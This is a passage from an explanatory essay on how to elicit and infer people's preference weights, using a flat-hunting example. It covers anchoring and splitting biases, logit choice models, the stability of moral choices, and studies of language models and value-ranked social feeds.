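When labels are pulled toward equal weights, an evaluation rewards a translator for ignoring what the speaker said. Suppose someone's true weights for rent, commute, size and noise are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their answers fall halfway between these and equal weights, at 0.375, 0.275, 0.20 and 0.15. If those answers are used as labels, a translator that recovers the true weights has an average absolute error of 0.075, the same as a translator that gives every attribute 0.25 whatever the statement.

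### The influence of the first number

*Anchoring bias* is people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they consider. (The anchor here is that number, not a described situation that gives a robot's scale its meaning.) SMART starts with 10 points for the least important attribute, while swing weighting starts with 100 for the most important. Pöyhönen describes how the same person might give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points with SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. When each score is divided by the total, the most important attribute has a weight of 0.50 with SMART and 0.29 with swing weighting, and the least important has 0.07 with SMART and 0.21 with swing weighting.

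*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) found the same pattern among students choosing a form of transport. SMART produced lower weights for the least important attributes and higher weights for the most important than swing weighting did. Translators that tend to return extreme weights would therefore score better with SMART answers as labels than with swing answers, and the reverse would hold for translators that tend to return moderate weights.

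The trade-off method has no obvious starting number, but Sun and colleagues argue that it is open to anchoring too. They asked 336 people in six European countries about flats that differed in rent (600 to 1,500 euros), distance to work (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Each participant compared the other attributes both with their most important one and with their least important one. Someone with consistent preferences would get the same weights either way, but the average weight of the middle attribute was 0.27 from comparisons with the most important attribute and 0.33 from comparisons with the least important.

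For example, one participant directly compared the full improvements in distance to work and rent, and valued the first at 0.42 of the second. They also valued the improvement in distance to the shops at a quarter of the improvement in rent and half of the improvement in distance to work, which implies a ratio of 0.50 rather than 0.42.

To see whether such differences affect decisions, Sun and colleagues simulated sets of five flats and ranked each set twice for each person, using the weights from one set of comparisons and then the other. The average agreement between the two rankings was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Roughly 15% of pairs of flats would have changed order.

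Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from anchoring, in which people start from an attribute's worst level and stop adjusting too early. Their experiment did not vary the starting level, so it is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of anchoring. They recommend combining both sets of comparisons. The combined weights fell between the two originals or matched one of them, as expected of a compromise, but this doesn't show that they were closer to what people wanted.

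Even a small effect could change the flat-hunter's choice. The analyst uses the trade-off method to find the rent at which a flat with a 50-minute commute is as good as one with a 10-minute commute at 1,200 euros. The true answer is 880. If the analyst starts at 800 and the flat-hunter stops too early, at 860, a minute saved seems to be worth 8.50 euros and flat C still comes out best. If the analyst starts at 1,200 and the flat-hunter stops at 920, a minute seems to be worth 7 euros and flat A comes out best instead.

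### Dividing an attribute into parts

An attribute often gets more weight when the analyst divides it into parts. Researchers now call this *splitting bias*. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examined how weights changed as objectives became more detailed. Pöyhönen reports a case with two objectives, one with four parts and one with two. On average, people gave the first about half the total weight when they judged it as a whole, but when they weighted its parts separately, those weights added up to 0.64.

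Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, connect splitting with the drift towards equality. They suppose that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards what they really want. A simple version of this idea is

ŵ = (1 − a)/n + a × w

where w is the true weight, ŵ the weight the person gives, n the number of attributes and a how far the person adjusts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

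Suppose the flat-hunter starts from equal weights and adjusts only a third of the way toward 0.44 for the commute. With rent and commute as the only attributes, they give the commute 0.48, and flat C still wins. If the analyst splits the commute into the walk to the station and the train journey, the commute starts with two of the three equal weights and ends with a total of 0.59. Flat B then wins if both parts of the journey vary in proportion, which costs this person 90 euros a month.

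Not everyone behaves like this. One participant in Pöyhönen's case was nearly consistent, giving the objective with four parts a weight of 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts. Other people's weights fell when an attribute was split. Pöyhönen blames the habit of using numbers mainly to show order. Someone who gives two attributes 100 and 80 points may give three attributes 100, 80 and 50, so each attribute's share of the total depends on how many are on the list.

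Experimenters who ask speakers for their weights still have some influence over the answer, because they write the list of attributes. They can raise the total weight of the commute just by splitting it into more parts. A translator that works from the same list may have the same bias, in which case its errors will match those in the labels and its score will be too high. To check for this, an evaluator can ask some speakers to weight the whole attribute and others to weight its parts, then compare the first weight with the sum of the others.

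Jacobi and Hobbs also use their model to correct the weights people give. The correction assumes that each person has a true weight that their answers distort, and many psychologists doubt that.

### Whether there is an answer to find

In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two opposite views of how people answer questions about values. On one view, people already have an opinion on almost anything, and the researcher's job is to ask clearly enough to get it. On the other, people have firm values only about a few basic matters and must work out the rest when someone asks. Fischhoff also allowed for positions in between. The flat-hunter, for example, might know that they hate long journeys and worry about money, but never have considered how much they would pay to save a minute of travel.

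Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed evidence for the second view, much of it about preference reversals. Many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. If people looked up a stored value each time, choosing and pricing should put the gambles in the same order. Slovic concluded that people often build a preference while answering, and that what they build depends on the question. Such a *constructed preference* need not be arbitrary, since the person may draw on long-held values.

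In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), Payne, Bettman and Schkade accepted that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and considered how to help people do this well. They proposed a "building code" for those who measure preferences, with ways to avoid common faults such as overlooking an important objective or relying on whatever information is easiest to use. In their view, an analyst can judge an answer by how the person reached it, even if there was no earlier answer to compare it with.

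The economist Charles Plott gave the best-known reply in 1996, with the *discovered preference hypothesis*. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they act on them. Their early answers contain mistakes, which should fade as they learn. Someone who has rented three flats and commuted from each would then give steadier weights than someone looking for their first.

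Disagreement between methods cannot settle this dispute. We assumed that the flat-hunter has a fixed trade-off, yet rounding alone produced weights from 0.33 to 0.50. Stable values and awkward scales could likewise explain some of the differences that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found. But if people's answers become more consistent with practice, that does not prove they are discovering preferences they already had, because they might be learning to stick to a preference they have just formed.

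People probably also differ in how sure they are of their preferences, and the same person can be sure about rent but unsure about noise. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, suggest that people sometimes feel ready to express a preference and sometimes do not. People who don't feel ready should be more likely to pick a middle option, which other researchers have interpreted as a sign of uncertainty. Flat C is a middle option on both rent and commute, so someone might pick it because they trade minutes for euros at 8 to 1 or because they have no idea what a minute is worth. An evaluator should ask speakers how sure they are before treating their weights as facts about them.

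### How well people know their own weights

Recent experiments have tested the narrower question of whether people can report the weights behind choices they have just made. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then rated how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights fitted to the choices.

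The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and students in the field, who predicted an average of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Other people did worse than the choosers at identifying the choosers' weights, even though they saw every choice and were offered a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is good evidence for asking speakers before readers, since a panel that sees one sentence has much less information than these observers had.

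Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, were more pessimistic about how well people can report their own weights. Their participants made 14 choices among hypothetical high schools that differed on seven attributes, then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. Across four studies, the average correlation between these percentages and the weights fitted to their choices was between 0.34 and 0.54. Parents of high-school-age children were no more accurate than a general sample.

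Fitted weights also contain errors, so Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. In the three studies with the same basic design, correlations averaged 0.77 to 0.79 for the simulated people and 0.48 to 0.54 for the real participants. Replacing the fitted weights with the stated ones would have changed 16% to 21% of the choices.

Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the nine attributes, while Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across all the people. If everyone cares most about graduation rates and says so, the first kind of correlation goes up. The second kind goes up only if people who say they care more than others really do, so it is a harder test and a more relevant one for an evaluation that needs to tell speakers apart.

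The homes task was easier in other ways too. About half of the participants relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Without those participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, and laid out the attributes in a table. People who browse listings over several weeks may know less about what swayed them.

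Reported and fitted weights can be highly correlated and still differ considerably in size. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen note that the weights 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70 correlate almost perfectly with 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, although the two sets would often lead to different decisions. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their weights did not have to add up to 1, so these figures do not apply directly to the flat-hunter's weights. But an error of 0.13 would change the flat-hunter's commute weight to 0.31 or 0.57, which would lead to choosing A or B respectively.

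These results do not show whether people construct or discover their preferences. Someone could form a way of choosing during the first ten choices, stick to it for the other ninety and report it accurately. The results suggest that people's answers are useful, at least for identifying which attributes matter to them, but that an evaluator should be wary of treating the weights as accurate to two decimal places.

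### What analysts do with the conflicts

Decision analysts deal with these problems by treating a person's first weights as a draft. They ask for the weights in more than one way, show the person where the answers conflict and let them revise. Borcherding and colleagues recommend the trade-off method together with pricing out, as long as an analyst works through the trade-offs with the person to remove contradictions. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen advise using several methods and asking more questions than the calculation needs.

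Suppose the flat-hunter gives the commute 60 points out of 100, which fits what they said about it. Later they say that cutting the journey from 50 minutes to 10 is worth 320 euros a month. That works out at 8 euros a month for each minute saved, but the points imply 15. An analyst who averaged the two would get 11.50, a figure the person never gave and might not accept.

Describing the conflict in terms of flats is more useful. B saves 20 minutes compared with C but costs another 250 euros a month, so it is the better choice at 15 euros a minute and the worse one at 8. The analyst asks whether the 20 minutes are worth 250 euros a month, and the flat-hunter decides that they are not and lowers the points given to time. The flat-hunter has corrected the weight by considering a choice they understand better than points.

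The analyst then tests whether the remaining uncertainty matters. C is the best flat if a minute is worth between 7.50 and 12.50 euros, so two questions are enough. The analyst asks whether the flat-hunter would pay 150 euros more than for A to save 20 minutes, and whether they would pay another 250 to save 20 more. If they say yes to the first and no to the second, C is the right choice, whether they value a minute at 8 euros or 9.

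In *preference programming*, people give a range for each weight instead of one number, then narrow the ranges until one option is clearly better than the rest. Pöyhönen helped test it with groups discussing traffic plans, where it gave the discussion some structure and helped the groups make progress.

There is less evidence that such conversations remove the biases. Pöyhönen found signs that learning how a weighting method works reduces them, but the groups were small and she called the results preliminary. She thought it was still unknown whether a skilled analyst is enough to prevent them. An analyst can also introduce new biases. If the analyst presents 8 euros as the sensible figure and 15 as the mistake, an unsure person may simply agree.

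The practice gives the speaker the final say over the weights, but the answer that counts is the one they stand by after seeing its consequences. A number typed into an online form has less authority. Pöyhönen warns that surveys without follow-up resemble the laboratory experiments in which the biases appeared. The analyst, or the evaluator in the same role, is responsible for the questions, the list of attributes and the order in which they come up, and should publish these with the label. If the speaker's answers still conflict after revision, the label should include the whole range they are willing to defend.

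A label from such a conversation also contains more information than the original sentence. The flat-hunter arrived at 8 euros a minute after pricing a shorter journey and thinking about flats B and C, but the translator is given only "a short commute matters more to me than rent". The gap between the translator's weight and the revised weight therefore reflects both how much the sentence left out and how well the translator interpreted it. To separate the two, an evaluator can also give the translator the speaker's later answers and see how much of the error remains.

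## Inferring weights from choices

The flat-hunter found it easier to choose between flats B and C than to divide 100 points between rent and commuting time. An evaluator can therefore ask only for choices and work out the weights from them, so the speaker never has to produce a number.

Even a few choices rule out many weights. If someone picks C over both A and B, and those choices follow their own trade-off, they must value a minute at between 7.50 and 12.50 euros. More choices would narrow this admissible set, which contains all the weights compatible with their choices. But most people eventually contradict themselves, and then no weights fit all their choices, so analysts use a model that allows for errors.

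### The logit model

Suppose the flat-hunter judges each flat by its true value to them plus a random error. Measured in euros, the true value V is minus the rent, minus 8 euros for each minute of commuting. In the *logit model*, the chance of choosing flat x over flat y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(x) − V(y)) / s))

where s, also in euros, sets the size of the errors. If s is tiny, the flat-hunter nearly always picks the better flat. If it is huge, they might as well toss a coin.

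The analyst knows neither the 8 euros nor s, so the version they fit has one unknown coefficient per attribute:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁ × difference in rent + b₂ × difference in commute)))

A program then searches for the values of b₁ and b₂ that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose it finds −0.010 per euro and −0.08 per minute. Both are negative because people are less likely to choose a flat with a higher rent or a longer commute. Dividing the second by the first gives 8 euros a minute.

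Each weight is the coefficient times the attribute's range, divided by the sum of those products. The 400-euro range of rents is worth 400 × 0.010 = 4 on the model's scale, and the 40-minute range of commutes is worth 40 × 0.08 = 3.2. The commute weight is 3.2/(4 + 3.2), or 0.44.

The next table shows what happens if the same person chooses more erratically.

| | Errors of size s = 100 euros | Errors of size s = 200 euros |
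|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on rent | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Coefficient on commute | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Chance of choosing C over B | 71% | 61% |
| Chance of choosing C over A | 52% | 51% |
| Implied price of a minute | 8 euros | 8 euros |
| Weight on commute | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Each coefficient is the value of a unit divided by s, the scale of the errors, so doubling s halves both coefficients and leaves their ratio unchanged. An evaluator cannot tell from the choices whether someone cares half as much about everything or is twice as erratic. The evaluator should therefore compare a translator's weights with the ratio, not with the raw coefficients.

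Some people may also answer at random. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, note that if a fifth of respondents did so, the coefficients in their linear model would shrink by a fifth and the ratios would stay the same. This holds only if the errors affect all the attributes equally. If the flat-hunter forgot to check the commute in a quarter of their choices but responded to rent as usual, a linear model would give a value of about 6 euros per minute of commuting, which selects flat A.

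Perfectly consistent choices cause a different problem. If some set of weights explains every choice, the program can always improve the fit by making the coefficients larger, so it never reaches a final answer unless the analyst adds a penalty for large values. The choices then narrow the price of a minute only to a range. A few mistakes on close calls make that price easier to estimate.

It can take many choices to get a precise figure. If a minute off the commute is worth 8 euros to the flat-hunter, they will accept 40 minutes off for 320 euros half the time. If a minute is worth 7 euros, they will accept about 40% of the time (with errors of 100 euros). Telling 40% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes around 100 answers. Pairs where one flat is obviously better are easier to answer but give almost no information about what a minute is worth.

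### Why choices make an attractive label

Inferring weights from choices avoids much of the trouble with numeric scales, since someone choosing between two flats does not have to decide what 7 out of 9 means. It also gives a rate of exchange between attributes, which stays the same when flat D is added to the options.

The best argument for using choices is that the evaluator's weights can be tested and found wrong. The evaluator fits the weights to some of the speaker's choices, then checks how many of the others they predict. The same test can be applied to a translator that has seen only the speaker's sentence. The shortlists that speakers ranked by hand for LISTEN are choice labels of this general kind.

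A translator can't be expected to predict every choice, however, because people don't always choose consistently. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of invented life stories that differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other ways, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. If each person picks the story they prefer with the same probability every time, that probability is about 85%. Even a translator that knew their preferences perfectly would then get about 15% of the choices wrong, so an accuracy of 80% would be close to the maximum.

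Better predictions of people's choices can also come with less accurate weights. Abdel Haq and colleagues put the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, once answering immediately and once reasoning first. Either way, its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36, but moved the model's trade-offs further from theirs. Judging by the fitted coefficients, the weight on longevity relative to income was about 45% higher than people's when the model answered immediately, a gap that could be due to chance, and more than twice people's when it reasoned first.

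Those results concern the average American. When the researchers gave the model each respondent's age, family situation and attitudes to money, work, risk and longevity, its answers did not meaningfully improve. This should worry anyone who builds a translator, because self-reported attitudes are very close to stated values.

### How often people repeat a moral choice

If people choose differently from one week to the next, a label based on one session may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. Some of the best evidence on whether choices change comes from studies in which people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney.

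Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. For each of these pairs, the researchers calculated the share of sessions in which a person picked the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, the scores averaged about 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and 86% to 88% for controversial ones. Only five participants made the same choice every time for all six pairs.

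The 86% figure overstates how consistent people were. Given how much the participants varied, a person who answered the same controversial pair twice would give the same answer roughly 80% of the time.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair. People's answers were least stable when a model fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores (rank correlation 0.54). Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls carry the most information about a person's trade-offs but are also the choices people repeat least reliably.

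The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two logit models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. The gap is surprisingly small, but the comparison is a little unfair because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more estimation error. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models fitted to separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions could therefore come from fitting each model to only 60 choices.

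Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study in which 404 participants each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to different sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot than for the most stable participants.

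People also changed in different ways. Some relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, as one would expect of a constructed preference, or they may have become tired and taken a shortcut. An evaluator should use the later choices in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

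Keswani and colleagues found weak evidence that people whose choices were stable described their own weights less accurately than other people did. Stable participants used few features but reported that several mattered, so their stated importance scores were further from the fitted ones. The difference was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them.

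Interviews show some of these changes as they happen. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant as they talked it through. Two of them reconsidered a patient's dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another participant began to use the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of their quality of life. A model fitted to this participant's choices would give working hours a large weight, even though the participant cares about quality of life.

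### What choices contain besides preferences

A person's choices can also be repeatable and still misrepresent what they want. The flat-hunter might rent flat A because C's landlord requires a higher salary than they earn. They might stay in a neighbourhood out of habit, or be tempted by the low rent and regret the commute every morning. In each case, the logit model would value a minute saved on the commute at too few euros.

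Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that people's choices are not automatically a better guide than what they say. They give the example of someone who believes life is priceless but doesn't fasten their seatbelt. Economists often estimate how much people value their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But these jobs differ from safer ones in other ways, the people who take them may care less about risk than most, and few people are good at judging small changes in the risk of death.

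Hypothetical choices avoid some of these problems. In a constructed list of flats, an evaluator can vary rent and commute independently and leave out the landlord. But nobody has to live with the result, and habit and inattention can still affect the answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues' life stories are a choice experiment of this kind, so their argument does not favour asking for weights directly. It does mean that an evaluator cannot assume a speaker's choice is right when it conflicts with what the speaker said.

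### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behaviour is enough for a model to estimate both people's goals and their mistakes without further assumptions.

They describe a person by two things. The *reward function* R records how good each action is for them in each situation, and the *planner* p turns R into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

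p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour. The table gives three extreme accounts that each fit all of the flat-hunter's choices.

| What they want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Exactly what they do, every time | Perfectly |
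| Nothing | By fixed reflexes that serve no goal |
| The opposite of what they do | As badly as possible |

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, and find that preferring simpler accounts doesn't pick out the sensible one. The three absurd accounts are among the simplest available because they add almost nothing to a plain description of the behaviour. A sensible account will be longer because it has to describe the person's particular goals and biases. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible account gives another account of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

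Suppose the flat-hunter keeps choosing A over C on a website that shows the rent in large type and hides the commute behind a link. A minute may be worth only 6 euros to them, or it may be worth 8 and they rarely click the link. The evaluator redesigns the page to show both figures equally prominently, and the flat-hunter switches to C. The switch could mean that the first page misled them, as most of us would say, or that the second page made them fuss about the commute. To rule out the second explanation, the evaluator has to assume that people choose better when they can see all the information.

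Critics have replied that similar reasoning would seem to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, yet physicists can tell them apart. Perhaps simplicity is enough to identify preferences as well. Or perhaps it is not enough in either case and physicists also rely on other assumptions, which would not help an evaluator much.

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inferring preferences if researchers add what they call normative assumptions, and they note that people often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. Some researchers have inferred people's goals together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, by deciding in advance what form the bias takes. The logit model likewise assumes that mistakes are random and do not favour one attribute over another. That may be reasonable for two flats in a plain table,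 but it is a poor assumption for the website.

The evaluator can also draw assumptions from the speaker's own words. If someone says that a short commute matters to them, the evaluator can assume that they prefer a shorter commute to a longer one. But if the evaluator uses the statement to interpret the choices, the choices are no longer an independent check on how a translator interprets the statement.

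### Choices by language models in hospital roles

Language models now make choices on people's behalf, and analysts can fit weights to those choices too. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues tested this in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* by assigning hospital roles to small Qwen3.5 models. They obtained weights from the models' ratings in one study and from their choices in another. They did not compare the agents with real patients or staff, so the results test only the method and can't be used to infer what people in hospitals want.

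In the first study, an intake agent, a provider agent and a scheduler agent used a scale of 1 to 9 to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime. As expected, the overtime ratings rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points when the clinic's description showed the session running late with more projected overtime. In all twelve combinations of agent and clinic condition, the agent gave the criterion linked to its role more relative weight than the other agents did.

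Much of this disappeared after the agents discussed their ratings for three rounds. When they exchanged only scores, three of the twelve role differences were still clearly present and six had clearly reversed. When they also exchanged arguments, one remained and three had reversed. The average response to higher overtime fell from 2.5 points to 1.0 with scores alone and 1.3 with arguments. Averaging the ratings instead necessarily preserved all twelve differences, because it moves the scores closer together without changing their order.

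The second study used choices. Patient, physician and operations agents compared ways of running a minor injuries unit attached to an emergency department. Shorter waits required the unit to open for more hours a week. Boresta and colleagues fitted a logit model with an extra term for order:

P(option with shorter wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ × time saved − θ₂ × extra hours + γz)))

z is 1 if the option with the shorter wait came first and −1 if it came second, so γ measures the effect of coming first on the choice. Time and hours are rescaled so that 15 minutes and 63 hours each equal 1. The weight on waiting time is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂).

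Each agent saw 24 pairs in both orders for fitting, and the researchers kept another 31 pairs for testing. The smaller of the two language models, with 9 billion parameters, chose whichever option came first in 85% to 90% of the test questions. The logit model predicted its choices with the same accuracy, no better than a model that used only the order. Across the three roles, this language model chose the same option in both orders for only 19% to 26% of pairs. It sometimes picked an option that was worse on both waiting time and hours, but only when the better one came second.

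The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, never made that mistake, but it chose the first option in 69% to 82% of test questions, depending on the role. Information about waiting times and hours clearly improved predictions for its patient and operations agents, but not for any of the other four combinations of model and role. For two of those four, the plausible weights on waiting time covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

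Order effects also occur in larger models and in people. Abdel Haq and colleagues found a significant order effect in people. GPT-5.4's effect was about five times as large as the human one and in the opposite direction when it answered immediately, and 1.7 times as large and in the same direction when it reasoned first. Showing every pair in both orders stops the effect from favouring one option, but it can't recover a trade-off from an agent that always picks the first option shown.

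Boresta and colleagues also checked whether the uncertainty mattered for decisions. They compared the option that scored best with the average weights against a *robust* choice, the option with the best worst-case score across all the plausible weights. The two differed in ten of sixteen outpatient comparisons and five of six emergency ones.

Those counts exaggerate the practical stakes in places. For the larger model's operations agent, the fitted weight of 0.64 makes a minute off the average wait worth about 7.6 opening hours a week. The average weight over repeated simulated fits was 0.66, which makes a minute worth 8.2 hours. Choosing between two of the options meant trading about 8.1 hours for each minute, so the small difference in weight changed the decision, but the robust choice scored only 0.2% worse under the average weight. If the researchers had instead compared the robust choice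 with the choice based on the fitted weights, the two would have differed in three of the six emergency cases, all with the smaller model.

### When fitted weights look wrong

Boresta and colleagues did not allow θ₁ or θ₂ to be negative, which ruled out finding that an agent liked longer waits. This constraint is a judgement by the experimenters, though it seems harmless. For two of the smaller model's agents, the coefficient on opening hours was exactly zero, so it might have been negative without the constraint.

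Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) faced a harder case in *REMOR*. To train a language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers, they needed to weight nine qualities of a review, including criticism, examples, suggestions and relevance to the paper. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for paired comparisons, to votes in which people had said which of two reviews was better overall. This model is the same as the logit model used for the flats when it is applied to attributes.

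Five of the nine weights came out negative, among them −0.74 for examples and −0.20 for criticism. Used as they stood, those weights would have trained the model to avoid both. Taechoyotin and Acuna called negative weights "not qualitatively sensible" and fitted a version that ruled them out and also allowed for ties. It predicted the votes better than the other versions they tried. After rescaling the weights to add up to 9, they had 8.67 for relevance, 0.16 for suggestions, 0.11 for discussing the paper's importance, and 0.01 for each of the rest. (The 0.01 was itself an adjustment, to stop any quality from dropping out completely.)

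The negative weights may have been a fluke, since the researchers cross-validated the weights on only 130 comparisons. They may also have arisen because some qualities tend to occur together, so that the weight for one reflected the effects of another. Or the voters may have disliked criticism, which Taechoyotin and Acuna find likely. If so, the constraint replaced the voters' preference with the researchers' idea of a good review.

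Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model with these weights and another that weighted all nine qualities equally. The first produced long, repetitive reviews, probably because its relevance score measured how much of the paper's wording a review shared. The researchers again relied on their own judgement and decided that the equally weighted model was better, although its weights did not come from the votes. They were probably right about the repetitive reviews, but they made the decision without asking the voters.

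The same thing could happen with flats. If expensive flats tend to be brighter and the evaluator has not recorded light, the fitted coefficient on rent may come out positive, implying that the flat-hunter prefers to pay more. Forcing the coefficient to zero would hide the problem and make it impossible to calculate a price per minute. Recording how bright the flats are and refitting the model would be better. An evaluator who constrains a sign should also publish the unconstrained coefficients and show the speaker which option scores highest under the constrained weights.

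## Asking people whether they accept the weights

An evaluator can also ask the speaker to approve finished weights or the resulting choice of flat. The question takes seconds, and the person the weights are supposed to represent gets to judge them. But some of the reasons people say yes have nothing to do with whether the weights are right.

### What a yes can mean

Suppose a translator gives the commute a weight of 0.70 and recommends flat B, explaining that a short journey matters most to the flat-hunter. Their true weight for the commute is 0.44, and B is the worst of the three flats for them. The flat-hunter could still sincerely answer yes to every question in this table.

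| Question | What a yes supports | Why the flat-hunter might say yes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation clear? | The speaker can follow the reasoning | It repeats their own sentence |
| Do you recognise your values in this result? | The result reflects something they care about | B has the shortest commute |
| Do you prefer it to this alternative? | It is better than that alternative | The alternative costs 1,300 euros and is 30 minutes away |
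| Do you still endorse it a month later? | The agreement has lasted | They have stopped looking at other flats |

A clear explanation is the weakest evidence. The people who rated explanations in the robot study, for example, never saw what the robot did with the weights. Recognition can reveal that weights have the wrong emphasis, but it reveals little about their size. A preference can reveal something about size, because someone who prefers C to B values 20 minutes less than 250 euros a month. How much it reveals depends on the alternative. Later endorsement is most informative when the speaker has lived with the result and could have learned something from it.

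### Recognising one's values in a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested recognition with people's own feeds on Twitter, now X. They used a version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o scored every post for each value from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed), using definitions and two posts the researchers had scored by hand. A program then ranked the posts by the weighted sum of their scores. The weights ran from −1 to 1, so users could lower or raise the ranking of posts that expressed a value. For someone with a weight of 1 on tradition and 0.25 on personal security, a post that scores 4 for personal security alone ranks equally with one that scores 1 for tradition alone.

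To check the scoring, the researchers used about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. The model's scores differed from the people's average by 0.95 points, slightly less than the 1.07 points by which an individual's scores differed from the average of the other raters. The 0.95 is less impressive on its own, because most posts do not express most of the values, so a model that often answers 0 will have a small average error. The model did worse than individual raters on stimulation, hedonism and achievement, by at most 0.21 points. Stimulation and hedonism were the most common values in the posts collected for the second experiment.

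In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then ranked each person's posts by one of that person's top values at a time, ignoring the other 18. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 from Twitter's ranking, without labels, and tried to pick the feed with more content reflecting the value. They were right in 76.1% of trials. Of the 141 participants, 52 got all four of their trials right, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

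Some values were much easier to spot than others. People picked the right feed in 90% of trials for caring, 62% for independent action and 47% for avoiding upsetting others, which is no better than guessing. (Power scored 100%, but in only four trials.)

This is good evidence that the scoring and ranking work, but not that the weights reflected the participant's own values. The question named the value and defined it, so even someone who didn't care about tradition could have picked out the feed with more of it.

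The second experiment came closer to testing acceptance. Another 250 people set their own weights with sliders and watched the feed change as they did. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then saw four new pairs of feeds and tried to identify which feed in each pair used their settings. They succeeded in 63.4% of trials overall, 72.6% if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more.

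Assuming people either recognised their feed or guessed, with guesses right half the time, those who changed one slider recognised it in about 45% of trials and those who changed more in about 23%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their planned test found no significant decline with each extra slider. Still, people seem to be worse at recognising a combination than a single emphasis, which matters here because translators usually have to produce several weights at once.

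Recognition also depended on the comparison feed. In a further check with 69 people, the researchers replaced Twitter's ranking with a random shuffle of the same posts. Among those who could move all the sliders, recognition was 69.4%, compared with 61.0% in the main experiment.

Neither comparison feed used another person's weights. Ranking by values brought value-laden posts of every kind to the top, so participants could have identified their feed as the more serious one without noticing whose values it reflected. The researchers tested only whether participants could recognize the feed that used their settings, within a single session, so the results don't show whether participants preferred that feed or would endorse the weights later.

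### One person, two sets of weights

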